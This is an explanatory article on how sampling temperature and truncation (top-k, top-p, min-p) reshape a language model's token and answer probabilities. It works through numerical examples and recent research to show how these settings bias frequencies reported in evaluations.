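# Sampling temperature and the answers language models give in evaluations

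## What is sampling temperature?

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, and temperature adjusts these probabilities before the software chooses one. Low settings concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, while high settings spread it more evenly.

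Most people encounter temperature as a setting that makes a chatbot more or less predictable. It also affects test results. Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and report how often it gives each answer, and those frequencies depend partly on the temperature they used.

### From scores to a token

In a simplified example, a model can complete the prompt "The best pet is a" with only three tokens: dog, cat or rabbit. A real model chooses among tens of thousands. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which can be positive, negative or zero. In this example, dog gets 1.79, cat 1.10 and rabbit 0.

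A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total so that they sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all the candidates. For the three pets, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to about 10. Dog therefore has a probability of 60%, cat 30% and rabbit 10%.

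The total is the denominator of every fraction, so each probability depends on the whole set of scores, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, states explicitly. Raising only the logit of cat makes both dog and rabbit less likely. Only the gaps between the logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

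The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line of length one. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, so dog takes up 0.6 of the line, cat 0.3 and rabbit 0.1. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the piece it hits is the next token. The software adds that token to the prompt, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the draw lands on a special token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, trace the idea of producing text by random draws to Claude Shannon in 1948 and to Miller and Selfridge in 1950.

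Aboulalaâ fairly complains that most accounts confuse two operations, transforming the probabilities and drawing a word from them. The model supplies only the probabilities, and there is no "best next word" until somebody adopts a rule for choosing one. Temperature is part of the transformation, so it changes the probabilities before a word is drawn.

### Dividing by T

The temperature, T, is a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

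p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature stretches or shrinks the gaps between logits, and only those gaps affect the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps. The pets' logits become 3.58, 2.20 and 0, and the exponentials become 36, 9 and 1, the squares of their original values. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, so the exponentials become the square roots of their original values, about 2.45, 1.73 and 1. Dividing by the new totals gives the following probabilities.

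| Next token | Logit | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Very large T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.79 | 100% | 78.3% | 60.0% | 47.3% | about 33% |
| cat | 1.10 | 0% | 19.6% | 30.0% | 33.4% | about 33% |
| rabbit | 0 | 0% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 19.3% | about 33% |

At T = 1 the division changes nothing, so this is the natural point of reference. Below one, probability moves from the less likely tokens to the more likely ones, which is called sharpening. The rarest token loses the largest fraction of its probability, and in this example rabbit falls from one draw in ten to about one in 46. Above one, the probabilities flatten. At every positive temperature the ranking stays the same, so dog remains more likely than cat, and no token's probability falls to zero.

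Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example with more extreme temperatures. Their prompt is "So long and thanks for", with four candidates whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top candidate, "all", has a probability of 44% at T = 1, 59% at T = 0.5 and 95% at T = 0.1. At T = 10 the four probabilities are between 23% and 27%. At T = 100 each rounds to 25%, so the model's scores have almost no influence on the choice.

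The formula can't be used at T = 0, because it would divide by zero. As T shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches one, so by convention T = 0 stands for greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes this convention, and so does Mistral AI, a French model developer. Other software rejects zero. In *Why ValueError*, a question on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, MengboZhou tried a temperature of 0.0 and got an error message requiring a strictly positive number and pointing to a separate switch for greedy decoding. The separate switch is arguably the more accurate design, since the T = 0 column of the table comes from greedy decoding and not from the formula.

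Greedy decoding gives the same text every time if the prompt and the model's probabilities are identical. Jurafsky and Martin write that this text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that this is why most systems sample.

Aboulalaâ also describes a second way of making the draw, which perhaps gives the best feel for what T does. A random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution is added to each scaled logit z_i / T, and the token with the largest sum is picked. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Multiplying every sum by T doesn't change which one is largest, so the method is equivalent to adding noise multiplied by T to the original logits and picking the token with the largest result. When T is zero there is no noise, so the token with the highest logit is always picked, and when T is very large the noise overwhelms the differences between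 the logits.

Temperature changes how the software uses the probabilities that the model has already computed, but the logits for a given prompt stay the same. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows".

### Where the name comes from

The term "temperature" comes from physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how likely a system at a given temperature is to be in each of its possible states. In suitable units, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E / T), where T is the temperature. At low temperatures the system spends nearly all its time in its lowest-energy states, and as the temperature rises it spends more time in higher-energy ones. Replacing −E with the logit gives the softmax with temperature.

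Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, carried the idea into neural networks. Their Boltzmann machine is a network of simple units, each either on or off, and every overall pattern of units has an "energy" that measures how badly it violates the constraints of a problem. A network that only ever moved to lower energy would get stuck in patterns that beat their neighbours without being the best available. So Ackley and colleagues let chance in. Each unit turns on with probability

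p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE / T))

where ΔE is the energy that the network saves by having the unit on, and T is, in their words, "a parameter that acts like temperature". They plotted the rule at temperatures of 0.25, 1 and 4. For a unit with an energy saving of 1, the formula gives a 98% chance of turning on at the lowest of these temperatures, 73% at the middle one and 56% at the highest.

This is the equation language models use, in the special case of two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the two-token softmax with temperature by the first exponential gives the 1985 rule, with the gap between the two logits in place of ΔE. Hinton (2007) notes in *Boltzmann machine* that the rule becomes deterministic at a temperature of 0, which matches greedy decoding in language models.

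Ackley and colleagues recommended starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually to search for a good solution. But in text generation, the temperature usually stays fixed for the whole reply, and users choose it to influence the style or reliability of the output.

### Top-k and top-p

Sampling often combines temperature with truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Truncation is useful because a real vocabulary contains many tokens that are each very unlikely but together have enough probability to matter. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. In a 500-token reply, the model would then almost certainly draw at least one of them and have to continue from it.

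Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens. In the pet example, k = 2 removes rabbit and raises dog to 67% and cat to 33%. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used k = 10 to generate short stories. They argued that fully random sampling lets in very unlikely words, and that the model has never been trained on such mistakes. They also tuned the temperature for each model.

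A fixed k fits some contexts badly, because hundreds of words may be reasonable after one phrase and only a single word after another. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, to deal with this. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies with the context. The evidence came from having GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model then among the best available, continue passages of web text. Without truncation, its text drifted into incoherence, and Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens. That evidence doesn't establish how far the diagnosis holds for much stronger models. Some programs don't truncate by default. For example, vLLM sets both temperature and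 top-p to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Temperature and top-p interact because software conventionally applies temperature first. In the pet example with p set to 0.95, dog and cat together have 90% of the probability at T = 1, so rabbit stays in and top-p has no effect. At T = 0.5 they have 97.8%, so top-p removes rabbit. Lowering the temperature alone would make rabbit rare, but it would still appear given enough draws, whereas after top-p removes it, it can't be drawn at all.

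### Learned, sampled and answer distributions

A distribution is a full list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the discussion so far has involved more than one of them.

The learned distribution is the set of probabilities the trained model computes, with T = 1 and no truncation. In the pets example, these are 60, 30 and 10%. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), which tests models at several temperatures, uses nearly the same term for the distribution at T = 1.

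The sampled distribution is the set of probabilities the software draws from after applying temperature and truncation. At T = 0.5 without truncation, these are 78.3, 19.6 and 2.2%. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for bounding the probabilities of a model's outputs, calls the sampled distribution the "effective distribution" and warns that the tool's bounds are meaningful only relative to it. The sampled distribution is guaranteed to match the learned one only when T is 1 and truncation is off. Aboulalaâ therefore considers those settings the correct choice for studying the model itself.

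Both of these are distributions over tokens, but evaluators usually care about answers. A model that answers freely might write "A dog", "Dogs, without question" or "I would go for a dog". Each string has its own probability, but all three give the same answer. The answer distribution records how often each distinct answer comes up for a prompt, whatever its wording. The probability of the answer "dog" is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that mean "dog", and someone has to decide which replies count. Because the replies come from the sampled distribution, each choice of temperature and truncation produces its own answer distribution.

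### What an evaluation counts

An evaluation gives prompts to a model, draws one or more replies to each, sorts the replies by answer and reports a number. If the questions have correct answers, the number is a score. For example, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 attempts at each problem and calculated the fraction that were correct. They write that with this many attempts, the fraction approximates the model's probability of being correct. They calculated it separately at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, so each fraction approximates the probability at that temperature. At T = 0 they drew a single attempt, since repeating it would add nothing.

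When a question has no correct answer, as in a survey of a model's opinions, evaluators report how often the model gives each answer, and that frequency depends on the temperature. If an evaluator collects 1,000 replies to the pet prompt at T = 0.5, around 783 will be dog, 196 cat and 22 rabbit, and the evaluator will report that the model chooses dogs 78% of the time. A colleague using T = 0 will report 100%, and another using T = 1 will report about 60%. All three have counted correctly, using the same model with the same logits. Collecting more replies would not settle the disagreement, because a million draws at T = 0.5 would only estimate the 78.3% more precisely. A reader who sees such a percentage without its settings has to ask whether it describes the distribution the model learned or the one the software sampled from.

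## What does a temperature below one do to the odds of each answer?

A temperature below one exaggerates whatever preference the model already has, and a short formula gives the exact amount. The formula is easiest to follow for questions with one-token answers, such as yes-or-no questions or multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, because the model samples only once. The effect on answers of many tokens is more complicated.

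### From logits to powers

The softmax with temperature starts from logits, but evaluators more often have probabilities. Let S be the softmax total at T = 1, so that p_i = exp(z_i) / S and therefore exp(z_i) = S × p_i. Raising both sides to the power 1/T gives

exp(z_i / T) = S^(1/T) × p_i^(1/T)

Substituting this into the softmax with temperature puts the factor S^(1/T) in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

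p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / sum_j p_j^(1/T)

Temperature raises each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the same formula and point out that starting from probabilities instead of logits loses nothing. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the software in effect squares the probabilities before rescaling them. In an online guide to sampling settings, Sebastian Raschka applies this temperature to five tokens with probabilities of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3%. The first rises to 73% and the last falls to 0.3%.

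Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes the sum:

p_T(i) / p_T(j) = (p_i / p_j)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two answers, meaning the ratio of their probabilities, to the power 1/T. Other answers don't affect these odds. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states this odds rule for a change between any two temperatures and notes that it distorts every ratio except a ratio of one.

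### Close calls and rare answers

Suppose a model's learned distribution gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared to 2.25 to 1, and "yes" comes up 69% of the time. At T = 0.7 the odds are raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and "yes" comes up 64% of the time. Greedy decoding always gives "yes". The table applies the same rule to other two-answer choices.

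| Learned probability of one answer | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | tie | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 69.2% | 64.1% | 60% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 90% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 1% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

An exact 50/50 split stays the same at any positive temperature, because the odds are one and one raised to any power is one. Greedy decoding has to break the tie and then gives the same answer every time. A near-tie also changes little until T gets close to zero. A 51/49 split becomes 52/48 at T = 0.5, but 100/0 under greedy decoding.

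The 1% answer's probability falls by a much larger factor. Its odds are 1 to 99, and squaring them gives 1 to 9,801, so at T = 0.5 it comes up about once in 10,000 draws. A 0.1% answer would come up about once in a million draws.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that model developers and software usually default to temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, although Mistral recommends 0.15 for some models. At 0.6, the 60/40 split becomes 66/34 and the 1% answer falls to 0.05%. At 0.15, the 60/40 split becomes 94/6.

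With more than two answers, sharpening raises the probability of the most likely one and lowers that of the least likely one (unless they are all tied), but the probabilities in between can rise or fall. At T = 0.5, the formula implies that an answer becomes more likely only if its learned probability exceeds the sum of all the squared learned probabilities. For the three pets that sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so cat, at 30%, becomes less likely. If five answers had probabilities of 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10%, the sum would be about 0.26, and the second answer would rise from 30% to 35%.

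How much a rare answer's probability falls also depends on how the other answers divide the rest. The figures in the table assume that one other answer has the remaining 99%. If 33 other answers had 3% each, the 1% answer would fall only to about 0.34% at T = 0.5. So no single correction factor works for every 1% answer at T = 0.5, and an evaluator needs to know roughly how the rest of the probability is divided.

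Mattei and Loureiro prove that, of all distributions with a given entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), the one closest to the original is the one that temperature produces. The theorem assumes a single most likely answer and measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions. This measure is a poor guide for anybody interested in rare answers, because under it, moving a 60/40 split to 69/31 is about twice as large a change as cutting a 1% answer to 0.01%.

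### Why more samples do not help

An evaluator looking for the 1% answer might draw 1,000 replies. The chance that none of them gives it is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004%, at T = 1. That chance rises to 24% at T = 0.7 and 90% at T = 0.5. For a 95% chance of seeing the answer, the evaluator would need about 300 draws at T = 1, 2,100 at T = 0.7 and 29,000 at T = 0.5.

Enough draws will eventually produce the answer, but they won't give its learned probability. Sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows, but sharpening also adds bias, which makes the estimate settle on the wrong number. With 50 draws from the 60/40 question at T = 0.5, a typical estimate is 69% with a 95% margin of about 13 points either way, which includes the learned 60%. With 10,000 draws, the margin is under one point and 60% is far outside it, so the larger sample only makes the evaluator more confident in the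 wrong estimate.

Zero counts are especially misleading. By a common rule of thumb, an evaluator who sees no instances of an answer in 1,000 draws can conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 0.3%. At T = 0.5, this is correct for the sampled distribution, where the rate is 0.01%, but the rate in the learned distribution is about 1%, more than three times the bound. The odds rule can be inverted to estimate the learned rate from the sampled rate, but a count of zero provides very little information for that estimate.

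Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a product runs at T = 0.5 and the evaluator wants to know how often its users will see an answer, 0.01% is the right figure and an estimate made at T = 1 would be biased. The error comes from measuring at one temperature and drawing conclusions about the model itself, or about a product that runs at another temperature. For example, an answer that comes up 100 times in a million replies at T = 0.5 would come up 10,000 times at T = 1.

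Averaging over several questions can hide the effect or even reverse it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a lower temperature always concentrates the distribution for a single choice, but they warn that this guarantee doesn't extend to averages. Suppose one question has a learned "yes" rate of 99% and another has 40%, for an average of 69.5%. At T = 0.5 the rates become 99.99% and 30.8%, and the average falls to 65%. Under greedy decoding they become 100% and 0%, and the average is 50%. An evaluator who reports only the average could easily conclude that the model has become more balanced, even though its answers to each question have become more lopsided.

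### The opposite error above one

A temperature above one moves the odds closer to even, so it understates preferences and overstates rare answers. At T = 2, the odds are raised to the power of one half, so an answer with a 1% probability at T = 1 comes up 9% of the time, and a 60/40 split narrows to 55/45.

In a real vocabulary, the error can be far larger than a two-answer example suggests, because a high temperature raises the probabilities of so many unlikely tokens. Suppose one sensible token has 97% of the probability and 30,000 implausible tokens share the other 3% equally, so each has a probability of one in a million. At T = 2, each token is weighted by the square root of its probability, which is one thousandth for each implausible token. Their combined weight is 30, against about 0.98 for the sensible token, so they have 97% of the probability. They have about 75% at T = 1.5 but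 less than 0.01% at T = 0.7, which is why low temperatures produce tidy text.

### What truncation adds

Truncation can remove a rare answer altogether, as top-p did to rabbit in the pet example. In a 99/1 choice with top-p set to 0.95 and T = 1, the first answer reaches 0.95 by itself, so the second answer's probability becomes zero. When there are two answers, this setting removes either one if its probability is 5% or less, and otherwise changes nothing. A model that would give an answer 4% of the time therefore never gives it, while a model that would give it 6% of the time still does so at that rate.

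Not all the tokens that truncation removes are nonsense. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and checked whether truncation would have allowed each token. Truncation would have removed 3.9% of the tokens with top-p at 0.95, 8.0% with top-p at 0.9, and 8.1% with top-k at 50. Human writers make some choices that models assign low probability, and presumably models also assign low probability to some of the answers that evaluators look for.

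Evaluators can also truncate by accident. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that a run that nominally varies only the temperature may inherit truncation from the software's defaults, and they kept such defaults for their own main set of generations. The Debian manual page for *llama-server*, the server program in llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, lists a default top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05. Min-p truncation keeps only tokens with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 1 but leaves these other defaults in place will never see the 1% answer in a 99/1 choice.

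### Why the order matters

Top-p adds up probabilities, and temperature changes them, so the result depends on which is applied first. Take a 90/10 choice with T = 0.5 and top-p at 0.95. If top-p is applied first, both answers survive because the leading answer has only 90%, and temperature then reduces the 10% answer to 1.2%. If temperature is applied first, the leading answer rises to 98.8%, so top-p removes the other answer and the model never gives it.

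Applying temperature before top-p therefore makes top-p remove much more likely answers at low temperatures than its value suggests. In a two-answer choice with top-p at 0.95, it removes any answer with a learned probability below about 11% at T = 0.7, and below about 19% at T = 0.5.

Above one, the order of temperature and top-p has the reverse effect. At T = 2, applying temperature first raises the 1% answer to 9% before top-p can remove it, whereas truncating first removes it. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, measured the size of this effect in text from ten models. With temperature first, the median number of tokens that top-p at 0.9 kept at each step grew from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. Truncating first would keep the same tokens at every temperature as at T = 1.

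Programs commonly apply temperature either before or after truncation. vLLM applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. Roush and colleagues report that the Hugging Face library and SGLang, another program for running models, also apply temperature first, whereas llama.cpp applies it last. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes top-p as choosing the candidates and temperature as then selecting among them, which suggests that truncation comes first, but it doesn't give the calculation. La Rosa explains that the order makes no difference for top-k because top-k depends only on the ranking of the tokens.

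La Rosa also tested the two orders on seven open models, using school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0 the orders are mathematically identical, so any difference there must be noise. This is decent evidence that the order matters little for accuracy in that range. It doesn't show how the order affects rare answers, because accuracy barely changes when an answer's frequency falls from 1% to zero.

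### Token probabilities before and after temperature

How much probability moves depends on how peaked a model's learned distributions are. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) measured this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their 500 creative prompts were story openings, requests for unusual uses of an object and scenes to continue. The model wrote one text of up to 300 tokens for each prompt at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.8 and 1.5). At every step the researchers recorded the largest logits and calculated the probabilities with and without the temperature, which gave about 438,000 pairs of distributions.

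For one measure, they took the smallest set of tokens that held at least 90% of the probability before temperature was applied, and calculated how much the same set held afterwards. The average was 100.0% at T = 0.3, 98.2% at T = 0.8 and 86.8% at T = 1.5. So at T = 0.3, the tokens outside the set had almost none of the probability, though they could have held up to a tenth of it before. This is because, under the odds rule, a 1% answer with only one alternative falls to about one in 4.5 million at that temperature.

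Parupudi and colleagues describe the T = 1.5 result as a leak of about 13 percentage points, which isn't quite right, because up to 10 of those points could lie outside the set before any temperature is applied. They also found that the number of tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability grew from about 1 to about 131 at T = 1.5. Both figures probably understate the flattening by a wide margin, because they were calculated from only the 200 or so tokens recorded at each step, and 88.4% of the tokens actually drawn came from outside the top 200. The top 200 therefore held only about 12% of the sampled probability on average, and covering 95% of that probability would have taken many more than 131 tokens. The problem is negligible at lower temperatures. At T = 0.8 only 0.09% of the drawn tokens fell outside the recorded 100, and at T = 0.3 none did.

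The three texts for a prompt also begin to diverge within the first few words, so comparing them across temperatures mixes the effect of rescaling with that of different preceding text. This matters most at T = 1.5, where two AI judges ranked the text last of the three on at least 499 of the 500 prompts. Once a text has become incoherent, the model's next-token distribution is probably flatter even before rescaling. Rescaling the same recorded logits at all three temperatures would separate the two effects.

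## What changes when an answer is many tokens long?

The odds rule is exact for an answer of one token. For an answer of 200 tokens, the software makes 200 draws and applies the temperature to each one. Setting T = 0.5 does not square the odds between whole answers as it does between single tokens. A lower temperature can even make a model's most likely answer less frequent.

### Token-level and sequence-level temperature

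The learned probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × ... × p(x_n | x_1, ..., x_(n−1))

Ordinary temperature sampling raises each of these factors to the power 1/T. At each step it also divides by a total, Z_t, so that the options for that token sum to one. The sampled probability of the text is therefore

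token-level: p(x)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_n), where Z_t = sum_v p(v | x_1, ..., x_(t−1))^(1/T)

Sequence-level temperature would raise the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and divide only once, by a total over all possible texts:

sequence-level: p(x)^(1/T) / Z, where Z = sum_y p(y)^(1/T)

Researchers usually call the sequence-level result the power distribution and write α for 1/T. The two distributions have the same numerator, but Z is the same for every text, while the product of the Z_t depends on which tokens came earlier. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that the distributions differ in all but degenerate cases. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call the belief that they are identical "a common misconception".

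Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with a probability of 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each text that starts with A then has a probability of 0.06, while the single text that starts with B has a probability of 0.4.

At T = 0.5, token-level temperature squares the first-token probabilities, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so A's share after normalizing is 69%. A's ten endings are equally likely, so each gets a tenth of that share. Sequence-level temperature squares the probabilities of whole texts. The ten A texts then have a combined weight of 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036, compared with 0.16 for the B text, so A's share falls to 18%.

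| | T = 1 | Token-level, T = 0.5 | Sequence-level, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts starting with A | 60% | 69.2% | 18.4% |
| Each text starting with A | 6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| The text starting with B | 40% | 30.8% | 81.6% |

The B text is by far the most likely one, but sharpening the distribution at each token makes it less common. Greedy decoding picks A at the first step, so it never produces the B text and can only produce texts that originally had a probability of 6% each.

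The gap arises because token-level temperature divides the weights of the continuations after A and after B by separate totals. After A, the squares of ten probabilities of 0.1 add up to 0.1, so dividing by that total multiplies the probability of every A text by ten. After B the total is 1, so dividing changes nothing. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Power Sampling* that one can get from token-level to sequence-level temperature by multiplying each candidate token's weight by the sum of the probabilities of all its continuations, each raised to the power 1/T. Here that factor is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of A become 0.225 to 1. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the same gap through the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out the continuations are. When T is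 below one, the more spread out a token's continuations are, the less weight sequence-level temperature gives that token relative to token-level temperature.

Ji and colleagues point out that the two methods agree on the last token of a text, because it has no continuations. One-token answers therefore follow the odds rule exactly. For longer answers sampled at T = 0.5, an evaluator can't recover the learned frequencies by taking the square root of the odds. This needs importance weighting, which weights each sampled text by the ratio of its learned probability to its sampled probability.

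### Attempts to sharpen whole texts

Ordinary software offers only token-level temperature because it can't compute Z, which is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. Several groups have tried to approximate sequence-level temperature, mostly hoping to improve models' reasoning.

In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call token-level temperature "myopic" because it adjusts the probabilities of only the next token. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on web text, giving more weight to passages that were likely under the original model, so that ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned models would approximate sampling at a sequence-level temperature of 0.95.

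Karan and Du changed only the sampling. Their method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a target distribution through many small random revisions. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It scores the new and old versions by their learned probabilities raised to the fourth power (α = 4, or T = 0.25), corrected for how likely the model was to propose each one. If the new version scores higher, the software keeps it. Otherwise, the software keeps it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. After ten such revisions, the model adds another block. The software never has to compute Z, because Z cancels when it compares two texts.

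They tested it on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions). The table below shows the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. The last column is for a copy of the model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

| | Base model | Low token-level temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
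| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling beat low token-level temperature in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested. But on MATH500, low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained, and power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens to gain the other six.

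Later work casts doubt on whether the method samples from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that at α = 4 the revisions amount to hill climbing, in which the software accepts almost any revision that makes the text more likely and rejects almost all others. For a related sampler, they reproduced most of the gains just by generating several texts in parallel and periodically keeping the most likely. They also trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do, but its gains over sampling at a low token-level temperature were noisy and depended on the model and the task.

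In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran Karan and Du's method on three other base models. The method scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on MATH500 than ordinary sampling at T = 0.6. On the harder AIME contest problems, it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. I would not read a published "power sampling" score as a measurement at a sequence-level temperature of 0.25.

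Sharpening whole texts is not clearly the better goal either. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compared rescaling after truncation at each token with rescaling once over whole texts, and found that rescaling over whole texts gave less coherent and more repetitive writing.

### How wording can reverse a majority

Token-level temperature changes the probabilities of individual tokens, but an evaluator counts whole answers. Suppose that at T = 1 a model replies to a yes-or-no question with "Yes" 40% of the time. The other 60% of its replies mean no and open in six different ways, such as "No", "Never" and "Absolutely not", each with a probability of 10%. The evaluator then reports a clear majority for no.

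At T = 0.5 the software squares the probabilities of the opening tokens. "Yes" then has a weight of 0.16, and the six others have 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, so "Yes" comes up 73% of the time. If the other six answers had all begun with "No", the first draw would have been between "Yes" at 0.4 and "No" at 0.6, and lowering the temperature would have increased the majority for "No".

| Share of replies meaning yes | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
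|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six different openings for no | 40% | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| One shared opening for no | 40% | 36% | 31% | 0% |

Both rows have the same answer distribution at T = 1, but at lower temperatures the result depends on where the wordings branch. Once the model has produced "No", it can continue in any number of ways without affecting the count. If only three of the six replies began with "No", "Yes" would come up 57% of the time at T = 0.5. The shared token also has to belong to only one answer. If every yes and no reply began with "Well", temperature would affect the choice between them in the same way at the next token.

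A shared first token can also distort the count when the evaluator wants to treat the answers that share it as different. Shih and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 30%, with the remaining 10% going to irrelevant replies. The first token "tap" then has a probability of 60%. If the irrelevant replies all share one opening token, "close door" falls to 20% at T = 0.5, while the two "tap" actions rise to 39% each. Greedy decoding never produces "close door", even though the three actions started with equal probability.

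One test of the effect used 1,400 multiple-choice analogies, in a version where three of the four options shared a first word. With greedy decoding, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large scored 31.7%, and the original scored 29.0%. This is weak support, since guessing would score 25% and the smallest GPT-2 did worse after the same fine-tuning.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had already described the underlying problem for evaluators who rank listed options by probability instead of sampling. Different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so an idea with many common phrasings can rank below one with few. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but it ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". In another example, the only sensible option listed, "Whirlpool bath", loses probability to "Bathtub", which is not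 listed.

To correct for competition between phrasings of the same answer, Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but lowered it from 58% to 54% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. The division also removes a general bias towards common words, so these changes don't isolate the effect of competing phrasings.

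*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition can't change the top-ranked option when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If the listed options in the yes-or-no example were "Yes" and "No", the gap would be 0.3 and the five other phrasings would have a total probability of 0.5, so the condition would fail. A prompt that gets the model to reply with exactly "Yes" or "No" nearly every time would satisfy it unless the two were almost tied. Such a prompt would also bring the sampled frequencies close to what the odds rule gives.

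### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A text then consists of a reasoning path and a final answer, and many paths lead to the same answer. The probability of an answer a at temperature T is a sum over all of them, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) writes it:

P_T(a) = sum of p_T(y) over all texts y that end in a

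Here p_T is the token-level distribution. Lowering T sharpens every choice along every path, but the sum need not sharpen in the same direction.

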